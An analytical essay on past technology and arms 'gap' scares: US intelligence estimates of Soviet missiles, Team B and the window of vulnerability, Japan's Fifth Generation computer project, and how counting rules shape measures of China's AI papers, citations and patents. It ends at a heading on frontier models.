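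The shock helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. It may also have made analysts less cautious. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 bombs they could use against the United States. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

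After the missile gap turned out to be false in 1961, the agencies began to forecast too few Soviet missiles. The table shows four of their annual estimates alongside the later counts that Garthoff gives.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 in 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 in mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 in mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 in mid-1976 | 1,601 |

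Even the Air Force, which had forecast far too many missiles before 1961, expected only 600 to 900 in mid-1970. The last two errors might have been larger if the United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed in 1972 to stop adding launchers.

Many critics of American defence policy nevertheless believed that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat, and that this drove the arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter checked for exaggeration by comparing every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defense secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972 with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast date. He preferred these statements to the intelligence estimates because they contained precise numbers and because the secretaries used them to justify their programmes. Their high figures were also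 supposed to be higher than any in the intelligence estimates, which should have made underestimates less likely.

He found 51 forecasts, each with a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times. The midpoint averaged 67 percent of the actual number for ICBMs, 74 percent for missiles on submarines, 77 percent for medium bombers and 91 percent for heavy bombers.

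These percentages understate the error, because many of the launchers were already built or under construction when the secretaries made their forecasts. Suppose the Soviets have 700 launchers built or under construction, a forecaster expects them to reach 1,000, and they end up with 1,600. The forecast is 63 percent of the actual total, but the forecaster predicted only 300 of the 900 new launchers, or a third. When Wohlstetter made a similar adjustment, he found that the Soviets had added three times as many ICBMs as the midpoints implied, and twice as many submarine missiles.

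Wohlstetter thought forecasters underestimated the Soviet force because American officials believed a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said there was "no indication" that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. Wohlstetter also thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed forecasters from overestimating to underestimating.

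The study disproves the claim that Americans *always* overestimated Soviet forces, but it is weaker evidence that they usually underestimated them. As Wohlstetter (1974) noted in a second article, the 51 forecasts came from two defense secretaries who predicted the same few forces year after year, so one mistaken belief about Soviet aims could make nearly all of them wrong. The period it covers also begins just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the most famous overestimates.

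Wohlstetter's result also depends on which weapons he counted. He included missiles and bombers but not defences against missiles. In the late 1960s, the intelligence agencies thought the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 interceptors, and the two countries later agreed to a limit of 100 launchers each. The agencies also expected Soviet missiles with several separately aimed warheads to arrive years earlier than they did. But a longer study would have found more underestimates too. In February 1960, at the height of the missile gap, the agencies expected the Soviets to level off at 250 launchers for medium-range missiles (which could reach Europe but not America), but the Soviets built 709.

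Wohlstetter's articles set off a wider argument in the magazine Foreign Policy, where Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, took the other side. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes Wohlstetter as arguing that there was no arms race because the Soviet Union was rushing ahead while America went backwards. His forecasting data can't establish that, because they compare the Soviet force with American expectations, not with the American force. Garthoff points out that the Soviets added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers from 1968 to 1972, almost exactly as many as the United States had added in the previous five years, before it stopped building launchers and started putting more warheads on each missile. In 1980 the United States still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

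### Team B and Soviet intentions

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, was convinced that the agencies were still underestimating Soviet weapons. It asked President Ford to let outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside panels studied Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and strategic objectives. The agencies' own analysts were Team A, and the name *Team B* usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes.

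The organisers deliberately picked people for Pipes's panel who were "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat, according to the panel's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). The panel had twelve weeks to find out whether it could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies thought. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside reviews and praised the two technical panels, but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the conclusions of Pipes's panel. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the official estimate more pessimistic.

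Asking pessimists to attack a consensus can be useful, as long as readers treat the result as a one-sided argument. Team B's main criticism, that the agencies were "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, was also fair. Wohlstetter had found much the same mistake in the forecasts of the 1960s. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B's report on these grounds and argues that American analysts still make some of the errors it identified.

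Team B then made a strong assumption of its own, that Moscow wanted worldwide dominance and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. Its members inferred this from Soviet doctrine, past conduct and the size of the build-up, and they interpreted ambiguous weapons accordingly.

The Backfire bomber is a good example. The CIA thought the Soviets meant to use it against Europe and China. Team B acknowledged evidence for this view. The Soviets had few tanker aircraft, crews seldom practised refuelling in the air, and the bombers flew short missions from bases unsuited to an attack on America. But every Backfire analysts had seen had a refuelling probe, and the Soviets were building another aircraft that could attack Europe, so Team B thought the Backfire could well be meant for attacking America as well. It also noted that the United States planned to attack the Soviet Union with its own limited-range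 bomber, the FB-111, by refuelling it on the way. This comparison showed what the Backfire could do, but using it to infer Soviet plans was itself a kind of mirror-imaging.

### The missing submarine detector

Team B's treatment of missing evidence was more troubling. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to destroy because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. The Soviets were spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, such as by their magnetism or wakes. The agencies saw little chance that this research would succeed within ten years.

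Team B found it "difficult to understand" that so much research had not yet produced a working system. It suggested that the Soviets might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" that American intelligence had not recognised. The lack of any visible system could not support that suggestion. Team B also reached a more modest conclusion, which was reasonable: the chance of Soviet success was above zero, and experts should review the evidence.

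Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

odds after finding nothing = odds before × P(nothing found | system exists) ÷ P(nothing found | no system exists).

Analysts will almost certainly find nothing if there is no system, and they can't be appreciably more likely to find nothing if there is one. So finding nothing can't make a hidden system appreciably more likely. Even if the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the odds would stay the same. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a system exists, and a 50 percent chance of spotting it if it does. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden system falls to about 11 percent. Heavy Soviet spending was a reason to start with a higher figure, but finding nothing was still a reason to lower it.

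The analysts who missed the Soviet bomb had made the reverse mistake. They had strong evidence of a large uranium programme and explained it away because they thought the programme was impossible.

### How the two teams' forecasts turned out

Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It worried that they would turn their medium-range SS-20 missiles into intercontinental ones, but they converted none. It criticised the agencies for expecting only a small force of mobile SS-16 missiles, but the Soviets deployed none. The submarine threat did not appear. Team B also described an intense military build-up that the civilian economy did not restrain, when Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of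 military spending.

Team A's record was not good either. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its past forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces, and Garthoff summarises the results:

- Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces.
- The agencies expected too much too soon in the initial deployment of 10 out of 17 new or modernised weapons, and too little in only one.
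- From 1978 to 1985, even their lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high.
- In 1975 they expected the Soviets to replace 94 percent of their old heavy bombers within ten years. The Soviets replaced about 15 percent, with newer Bears.

The agencies had made a similar mistake about Soviet defence spending. They estimated that it was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year after 1976, but in 1982 CIA analysts cut the figure to about 2 percent, with almost no growth in weapons purchases.

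It is unclear how much Team B contributed to these errors. Garthoff thinks it had little direct effect on the numbers, and that new evidence explains most of the changes that seemed to follow its advice. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, argues that Team B had more influence, especially on the agencies' judgments of Soviet intentions. The overestimates of modernisation began two years before Team B met, so it can't have been the only cause.

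### The window of vulnerability

The most serious fear of the period was that a Soviet attack could destroy America's ICBMs, which stood in about a thousand underground silos. By the late 1970s the Soviets were adding hundreds of warheads a year to their missiles. If these warheads were accurate enough, the argument went, the Soviets could destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBMs by firing only 210 of their 1,400 ICBMs. An American president would then have nothing left that could hit Soviet silos, and would hesitate to attack Soviet cities for fear of losing American ones. Moscow could exploit this advantage until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s. Supporters of the argument called this period the *window of vulnerability*.

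Accuracy mattered most. Analysts measure it by the *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. After Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected, the agencies put the CEP of the newest missiles at 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet test results, which Podvig found in Vitalii Kataev's papers at Stanford University, showed a CEP of 350 to 400 metres. The Soviets decided to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres only in 1983, and first deployed them in 1988.

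An error of about 125 metres may seem small, but it has a large effect. In the standard simple model, the share of silos that survive an attack is

0.5^(n(R/CEP)²),

where n is the number of warheads aimed at each silo and R is the distance within which an explosion destroys it. In 1981 the agencies thought that two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the American ICBMs. If an attack destroys 78 percent with a CEP of 250 metres, the same attack destroys only about 49 percent with a CEP of 375. (This ignores warheads that fail.) Podvig's fuller calculation, which used Soviet data on the size of the force and its warheads, showed that the Soviets barely reached the capability of the 1981 estimate in 1991.

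Garthoff suggests that the agencies may have been overcompensating for having underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s. But Podvig's data indicate that they were already overestimating it in 1974, before Team B met. They put the CEP of the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads at about 470 metres, while the Soviet figure was 650 to 700.

In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, undercut the fear even though it still used the old accuracy estimates. It pointed out that the United States had bombers and missile submarines as well as ICBMs so that it could survive the loss of one of them. The agencies had made the same point ten years earlier. Early in 1984 they revised their accuracy figures, and in their next estimate they postponed the date when the silos would become vulnerable by ten years, to the early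 1990s. By then the alarm had helped to win support for new American weapons, including the MX missile.

### Why the errors changed direction

The missile gap helped to push down the forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s. In 1974 Wohlstetter warned that it would be "unfortunate" to swing from underestimating Soviet forces to overestimating them. Garthoff thinks something like that happened. He thinks the low forecasts made officials more worried about the missiles the Soviets did build, which led to both Team B and the window of vulnerability.

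The past record would therefore have been a poor guide at either turning point. An official who discounted every forecast because of the missile gap would have been badly wrong for the rest of the 1960s, and raising every forecast in response to Wohlstetter would have worsened the overestimates of the following decade.

The forecasts were much more accurate when analysts had something to count. Wohlstetter found that American estimates of launchers the Soviets had already started to build came within 3 percent of the true number on average. The large errors were in forecasts of launchers not yet begun, where analysts had to guess what Moscow wanted. In 1960 most of the agencies assumed it wanted to deter an attack and to be able to strike first if war seemed certain. In 1965 they assumed it wanted only a satisfactory deterrent, and in 1976 Team B assumed it wanted to be able to win a nuclear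 war. The record of earlier warnings doesn't settle whether a new one is right, but a warning deserves more trust if it is based on things analysts have counted rather than on a theory of the rival's aims.

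## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. Its aims were public, unlike those of Soviet leaders, which American analysts had to guess. Over the next two years, prominent American computer scientists warned that their country was about to lose its lead in computing, and the result was a scare about an AI gap before the current one over China.

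### A computer built for logic

By the late 1970s Japanese computer makers had largely caught up with foreign ones, and the trade ministry, MITI, wanted a new goal. A committee it set up in 1979 held well over a hundred meetings to choose one. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, who wrote that the ministry wanted to stop catching up and take on something risky that would contribute to world science. Engineers sorted earlier computers into four generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense modern chips, so the committee called its machine the fifth generation.

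The committee bet on *logic programming*. An ordinary program is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules and asks a question, and the computer looks for a proof of the answer. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each use of a rule is roughly one *logical inference*. If programmers could write down what doctors or engineers know as rules, the same method might answer much harder questions.

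Hard questions can take millions of inferences, but many of these don't depend on one another, so several processors can work on them at once. The committee therefore planned a *parallel inference machine* with about 1,000 processors that would run logic programs directly and make 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. Computers of the time made 10,000 to 100,000 a second, according to a New York Times book review by Lehmann-Haupt (1983).

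MITI allowed three years for basic research, four for building parts of the system and three for the full prototype. It later added a year. The work began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who borrowed about 40 young researchers from Japanese computer companies.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

The best-known American warning was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had pioneered *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems in fields such as medicine and chemistry. He and McCorduck predicted that knowledge would become as important a source of wealth as land, labour and capital, and that Japan would sell it. They warned that Japan might achieve enough to make competing with it pointless, even if it missed its full goals, and that the United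 States would become "the first great post-industrial agrarian society".

Like most of the warnings about China, this was a forecast. *The Fifth Generation* estimated that the United States was still two to three years ahead, but "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*. Taken literally, this would mean that American research had stopped. A leader that keeps moving loses less than a day of its lead each day, unless the rival covers the same ground faster than the leader did. The book called for a national laboratory for "knowledge technology". Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest in the subject, as a founder of Teknowledge, an expert-systems company that later won Pentagon contracts as part of the American response.

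John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was more sceptical in a review of the book for the magazine Reason (1983). He thought the Japanese would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programs, because that was straightforward engineering. He doubted that they could make computers intelligent in ten years, because this required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the institute, he asked who was working on common sense, his own field, and was told that no one was. He also pointed out that 40 people were a tiny part of Japan's computer effort.

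### The American and European responses

American companies responded first. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, where they founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in which competing companies paid for shared research on chips, software and computer design. MCC opened in September 1983 with 19 members and received $300 million over the next eight years, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002).

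The largest American government response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wrote the first proposal in September 1982 and asked for about $650 million to $730 million over six years. His main argument was competition from Japan, which he wrote had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In the next full draft, in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival.

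Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, did not think the Fifth Generation was a major threat. He believed its main purpose was to get computers to translate Japanese, and that the Japanese had chosen a poor technical route. But Roland and Shiman write that the project gave him "a potent political lever" for raising money. Cooper also insisted on military products that Congress could picture. In the final plan, DARPA promised a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. It spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

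Britain set up the five-year Alvey programme with a budget of about £350 million, around £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. The European Community started ESPRIT, whose first phase had a budget of about 1.5 billion European Currency Units (the forerunner of the euro), half of it from industry.

The Japanese project was smaller than its critics had expected. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote, in a book excerpted in Creative Computing (1984), that MITI planned to spend about $450 million and that companies would match or even double that amount. MITI ended up paying the whole budget of 54.15 billion yen, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to $417 million. The two dollar figures are close only because the yen had risen. At the 1981 rate of about 220 yen to the dollar, $450 million was nearly 100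 billion yen, so MITI spent little more than half the amount they had expected. Strategic Computing alone, which was supposed to answer the Japanese project, cost more than twice as much.

### What the project had built by 1992

The engineers nearly met their hardware goals. They built five models of the parallel inference machine, and the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, lists one with 512 processors, about half the planned number. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation by Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), reported a speed of 150 million inferences a second, within the target range. But the applications were only demonstrations, and the computer companies had become disenchanted.

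By 1989 the project had narrowed its aims. At a demonstration in the United States that year, Fuchi said the main goal was now parallel processing and related programming, not understanding language (Los Angeles Times, 1989). In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The New York Times story on the offer, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

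Part of the trouble was technical. The researchers started with Prolog, a European logic programming language that normally tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first fails. Prolog had no built-in way to run many tasks at once, so the team designed KL1, a language in which a task that has chosen a rule can't go back to try another. This made it easier to divide work among processors, but programmers had to write much of the searching that Prolog did automatically.

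The special hardware also made the results hard to use. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy an unusual machine with few programs. The project's software was free, but most of the large KL1 programs needed one of the project's own computers. MITI had to fund a two-year follow-on project to get them running on standard computers.

Better hardware would not have given Japan a lead in AI, because the machines still needed the right knowledge and ways of using it. The Americans had the same problem. *ARPA and SCI*, the essayist Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's history, points out that Strategic Computing got its faster computers, but that expert systems did not scale up to use them. Both countries had invested heavily in writing down human knowledge as rules, and neither managed to do it on the scale they had imagined.

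The project's defenders judge it by other results. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven argues that the most valuable part was the plan, because it brought experts together, built a consensus about the future of computing and passed that consensus on to Japanese industry. *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, written by a visitor to the project's 1992 conference, credits the project with reviving worldwide interest in logic programming. The project also trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Tokyo Weekender counts 382 patents and 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, although these totals don't show whether anyone used the work.

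The project's defenders have a fair case if the aim was to contribute to science, as MITI had said from the start. Furukawa was also right to predict that parallel processing would become common, though on mass-produced chips instead of inference machines. But the project did not lead to the takeover of the computer industry that Americans had feared.

### Memory chips, where Japan did take the lead

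Kahn was right about memory chips. The main kind, DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. In 1978 American companies had roughly 70 percent of the world market and Japanese companies less than 30 percent. By 1986 the Japanese share was about 75 percent. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM, left the DRAM business in 1985.

Good evidence of this change appeared before the Fifth Generation project began. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, which bought memory chips from both countries, compared three American suppliers with three Japanese ones. Chips from every Japanese supplier failed less often than chips from any American one, both in tests on delivery and in use. This was stronger evidence than market share alone. American companies accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost to drive them out, which could explain a gain in market share but not more reliable chips.

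In 1987 fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing, and the federal government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half its budget. American companies had already lost the lead to Japan, and SEMATECH was a response to that loss. Japan's lead did not last, and South Korean companies took over much of the DRAM market in the 1990s.

Japan's success in chips was reasonable but limited evidence that MITI's next project might succeed too. The ministry had supported chip research in the 1970s, and some of the same companies were involved in the Fifth Generation. But DRAM was an existing product that Japanese factories learned to make better and more cheaply, while the Fifth Generation also needed discoveries, as McCarthy pointed out in 1983. The thinking computer was only a plan with dates, much like China's 2017 AI plan, so nobody could test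 it the way buyers could test a Japanese memory chip in 1980.

A company may have lost its market by the time sales figures are conclusive. Comparing product quality can give an earlier warning, since Hewlett-Packard's tests came five years before Intel gave up on DRAMs. A published plan comes earlier still and is a good reason to start looking, but it shows only what a government hopes to do.

### What the billion dollars bought

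Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed to achieve its central aim, machine intelligence. DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its support, so their conclusion is not simply the agency's own. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computer vision and expert systems had looked the most promising but disappointed the most.

The programme also had successes. Its work on speech recognition met or exceeded the original goals, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. DARPA also paid for research on computers with many processors, and for MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers have their own chip designs made cheaply. Gwern counts both as major successes and suggests that the failed vehicles helped lead to today's self-driving cars through DARPA's later robot races.

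DARPA's director claimed that DART, a program that planned military transport, saved more money during the 1991 Gulf War than DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. That claim deserves some caution, since it came from the agency that spent the money. Still, Roland and Shiman judge that Strategic Computing probably spent its money at least as well as other government research programmes.

It is harder to defend as an answer to Japan. The American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, but MCC, chip companies, software firms and others also contributed, and the Fifth Generation was going to fail anyway. The scare did change American research in one lasting way. A 1984 law protected research consortia such as MCC from some antitrust risks, and companies had registered more than 173 of them by 1991.

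The money might also have done more elsewhere. DARPA had built the forerunner of the internet, but Strategic Computing left out networking until the late 1980s, when the National Science Foundation had already taken the lead in supporting it. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the history, Bowen contrasts the huge sums spent on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no funding, and wonders what would have happened if the programme had backed networking instead. But since the web succeeded with so little money, it is not obvious that a large budget would have helped.

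## China's share of AI papers, citations and patents

Japan's Fifth Generation project produced 382 patents and more than two thousand technical reports, but it did not give Japan a lead in AI. China publishes and patents on a far larger scale. In 2017 its planners ranked it second in the world in AI papers and patents, and by most counts it now ranks first in both.

The most quoted figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. It counts about 258,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024, of which 17.8 percent came from China and 7.3 percent from the United States. Press accounts don't always match the report. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives China 23.2 percent of publications and 69.7 percent of patents, while the report gives 17.8 percent and 74.2 percent. The Next Web's figures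 are probably a year older.

Digital Science, a company that runs a large research database, made a stronger claim. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) says that China "matched" the combined AI paper output of the United States, Britain and the European Union in 2024, and that Chinese work drew more than 40 percent of the world's citations. The headline of Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) says "more than", but the article says "matched". Stanford HAI's figures support "matched", since the United States and Europe together had 18.3 percent of papers.

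The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, looks only at the most cited tenth of papers in each field. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), published in The Strategist, reported that China led in 69 of 74 technologies in 2021–25, up from 66 in 2020–24. One of the three it gained was natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. ASPI also saw a "high monopoly risk" in four AI fields, including machine learning, meaning that China publishes at least three times as many highly cited papers as the runner-up and has eight or more of the world's ten leading institutions. "Monopoly" is a strong word for a lead in published papers, because researchers in other countries can read and use them.

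| Measure | Period | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | Stanford HAI |
| Citations to AI papers | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | Stanford HAI |
| Most cited 10% in machine learning | 2019–23 | 36.5% | 15.4% | The Strategist |
| Most cited 10% in language processing | 2019–23 | 24.1% | 24.8% | The Strategist |
| 100 most cited AI papers | 2024 | 41 | 46 | Stanford HAI |
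| AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | Stanford HAI |
| Citations to AI patents | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | Stanford HAI |

### How counting rules change the ranking

In Stanford HAI's data, China has 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States but only 1.6 times as many citations. The United States is still slightly ahead among the 100 most cited papers, but its lead has shrunk since 2021, when it had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33.

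The American lead in the top 100 may also depend on how Stanford HAI assigns credit for papers with authors in several countries. It uses *whole counting*, which gives one full credit to every country with an author on the paper. ASPI (2024) uses *fractional counting*, which divides one credit among the authors, so each author on a five-author paper earns their country a fifth of a credit.

The choice between whole and fractional counting can reverse a ranking. Suppose Chinese teams write 46 of 100 papers, American teams write 36, and each of the other 18 has one American and two European authors. Under whole counting, the United States leads 54 to 46. Under fractional counting, it gets a third of a credit for each joint paper, or six credits in total, and China leads 46 to 42.

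Many papers in Stanford HAI's top 100 for 2024 are joint work, so ten countries and territories share 155 credits. Hong Kong is counted separately from mainland China, with 15 papers to the mainland's 41. Their combined total is between 41 and 56, depending on how many papers have authors in both places, so counting them together could easily erase the American lead of five papers over the mainland.

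The period covered also affects the comparison. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) covers articles that were already highly cited by 2022. Of these, 45 percent had an American author and 16 percent had a Chinese one. Counting only first authors lowers the figures to 35 and 12 percent. The American lead is large either way, presumably because the list includes many papers from before China's rise.

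All these measures rise with a country's output. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also measures quality, by dividing the number of a country's papers in the world's most cited fifth by the number it would have if its work were average. A country with 80,000 papers should have 16,000 in the top fifth, so if it has 8,000 it scores 0.5. The paper found China ahead in the number of AI papers but behind on quality. A country with a poor score can still lead in top papers. The country with 8,000 would be ahead of a rival with 20,000 papers and a score of 1.5, which would have 6,000.

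There is no agreed definition of an AI paper, so counts vary widely. Stanford HAI identified AI papers using software that compares titles and abstracts with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. Digital Science counted about 60,000 AI papers for the same year, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's total. Both found China roughly level with America and Europe combined, which gives some confidence in that comparison.

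More seriously, Stanford HAI could not assign 39.3 percent of the 2024 papers to any country. If those papers are distributed like the rest, China's true share is about 29 percent and America's about 12. The ratio between the two stays the same, but year-to-year changes are hard to trust. The American share fell by three percentage points in the year the unknown share jumped, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in its database. Stanford HAI also counts only papers in English, which probably understates China's output.

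Totals like these also mix journals with conferences. AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences such as NeurIPS, but Stanford HAI counted twice as many journal papers as conference papers in 2024. One of its few comparisons of countries at leading conferences covers "responsible AI", which includes work on bias and on how models reach their answers. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that the United States had 788 of these papers and China 322 in 2024, while a year later China had 812 and the United States 394. American researchers are unlikely to have halved their output in one year, so some of the change may come from how the papers were selected.

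### Home bias in citations

Researchers everywhere cite work from their own country more often than chance would predict. Because of this *home bias*, a country with many researchers can collect a lot of citations without having much influence abroad.

*Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) estimated how many citations each country should receive given its size and treated any excess from within the country as home bias. It found that China had the largest home bias of any major country, in nearly every field studied. After correction for this bias, China ranked fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. That ranking covers science as a whole, so it does not show where China would stand in AI.

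*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its authors compared real citations with a randomly reshuffled network that kept the volume of publications the same. By this standard, China's home bias was no stronger than that of other large producers and had been falling. Qiu and colleagues had found it rising for twenty years, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Is the West falling behind in science?*

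Both studies adjust for size, but there is more than one reasonable way to do that. Suppose a large country writes 30 percent of the world's papers and gives 48 percent of its citations to its own work, while a small one writes 5 percent and gives itself 20 percent. The large country looks more biased if we measure the gap in percentage points, since it exceeds its expected share by 18 points and the small one by 15. But the small country cites itself four times as often as expected, compared with 1.6 times for the large one, so it looks much more biased by that ratio. The choice of method can therefore change which country looks more biased, though it may not explain why the two studies disagree.

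Chinese researchers may also cite each other's work because it is the best on the subject, and the 2026 study acknowledges that its method can't separate this from favouritism.

Chinese AI papers drew 20.6 percent of citations in 2024 and American ones 12.6 percent. To make the shares equal, an analyst would have to discard nearly two-fifths of China's citations and none of America's. Home bias could therefore account for a good part of China's lead, but it could account for all of it only if it inflated China's count far more than America's.

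### Patents

Neither country's patent office officially labels patents as AI, so researchers have to identify them. The US Patent and Trademark Office trained a program to do this. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, built a better one by training a language model on the office's hand-labelled examples. They compared the two programs on *precision*, the share of patents labelled as AI that really are AI, and *recall*, the share of AI patents that the program finds.

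The new program had a precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 91.3 percent, against 40.5 and 37.5 percent for the old one. For every 1,000 real AI patents, the new program would find 913 and wrongly label about 28 others as AI, while the old one would find 375 and wrongly label about 550. These scores come from the hand-labelled examples, and the new program may do worse on borderline patents. It also counts a broad range of patents as AI, about a fifth of all those each country granted in 2023.

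Fang and colleagues count 183,302 AI patents granted by China in 2023 and 48,197 by the United States, a ratio of 3.8 to one. Stanford HAI uses a narrower definition and counts about 98,000 and 16,000 for 2024, or roughly six to one. But China also granted 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds as the United States in 2023. Its lead in AI patents on Fang and colleagues' count is no larger than its lead in patents generally, and may owe more to a national habit of patenting than to any special strength in AI. The lead is also recent. China passed the United States in 2020, and each country granted about 650,000 to 660,000 AI patents over the whole period from 2010 to 2023.

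Large companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google dominate American AI patenting. In China, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei share the field with universities and state-owned companies such as State Grid, the electricity network operator. A Harvard-led study of nearly 14 million Chinese patents found a similar pattern in 14 technologies that the Pentagon considers critical. *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that universities produced more than a quarter of Chinese inventions in those fields, against 3.3 percent in the United States.

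To test whether subsidies and official targets produce worthless patents, as sceptics suspect, Fang and colleagues measured how much a company's share price rose when it received a patent. Investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both countries, although American patents were worth more overall. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the study, extends this result to university patents, but universities have no share price, so the researchers used citations for them instead. They found that private Chinese companies were somewhat more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned companies than from other private companies.

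This suggests many of the patents contain useful ideas, but not that anyone makes money from them. Dan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese universities commercialise few of their patents and file few of them abroad. Filing abroad costs extra, so owners tend to do it only for inventions they think are valuable.

The two main sources disagree about who learns from whom. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American work than Americans do on Chinese work. Stanford HAI reported that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. The likeliest explanation is that Stanford HAI describes total citations, while Fang and colleagues allow for how many patents there are to cite. They measure the link from group A to group B as

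R = (B's share of A's outside citations) ÷ (B's share of all patents outside A).

A score above 1 means that A cites B more than chance would predict. China has so many patents that Americans could cite a large number of them and still score low. The adjusted measure is better for judging dependence, and it suggests that American technology is the main source of ideas. American patents also received 51.9 percent of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024. But that figure favours the country that started earlier, because older patents have had more time to be cited.

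### Why the counts say little about frontier models

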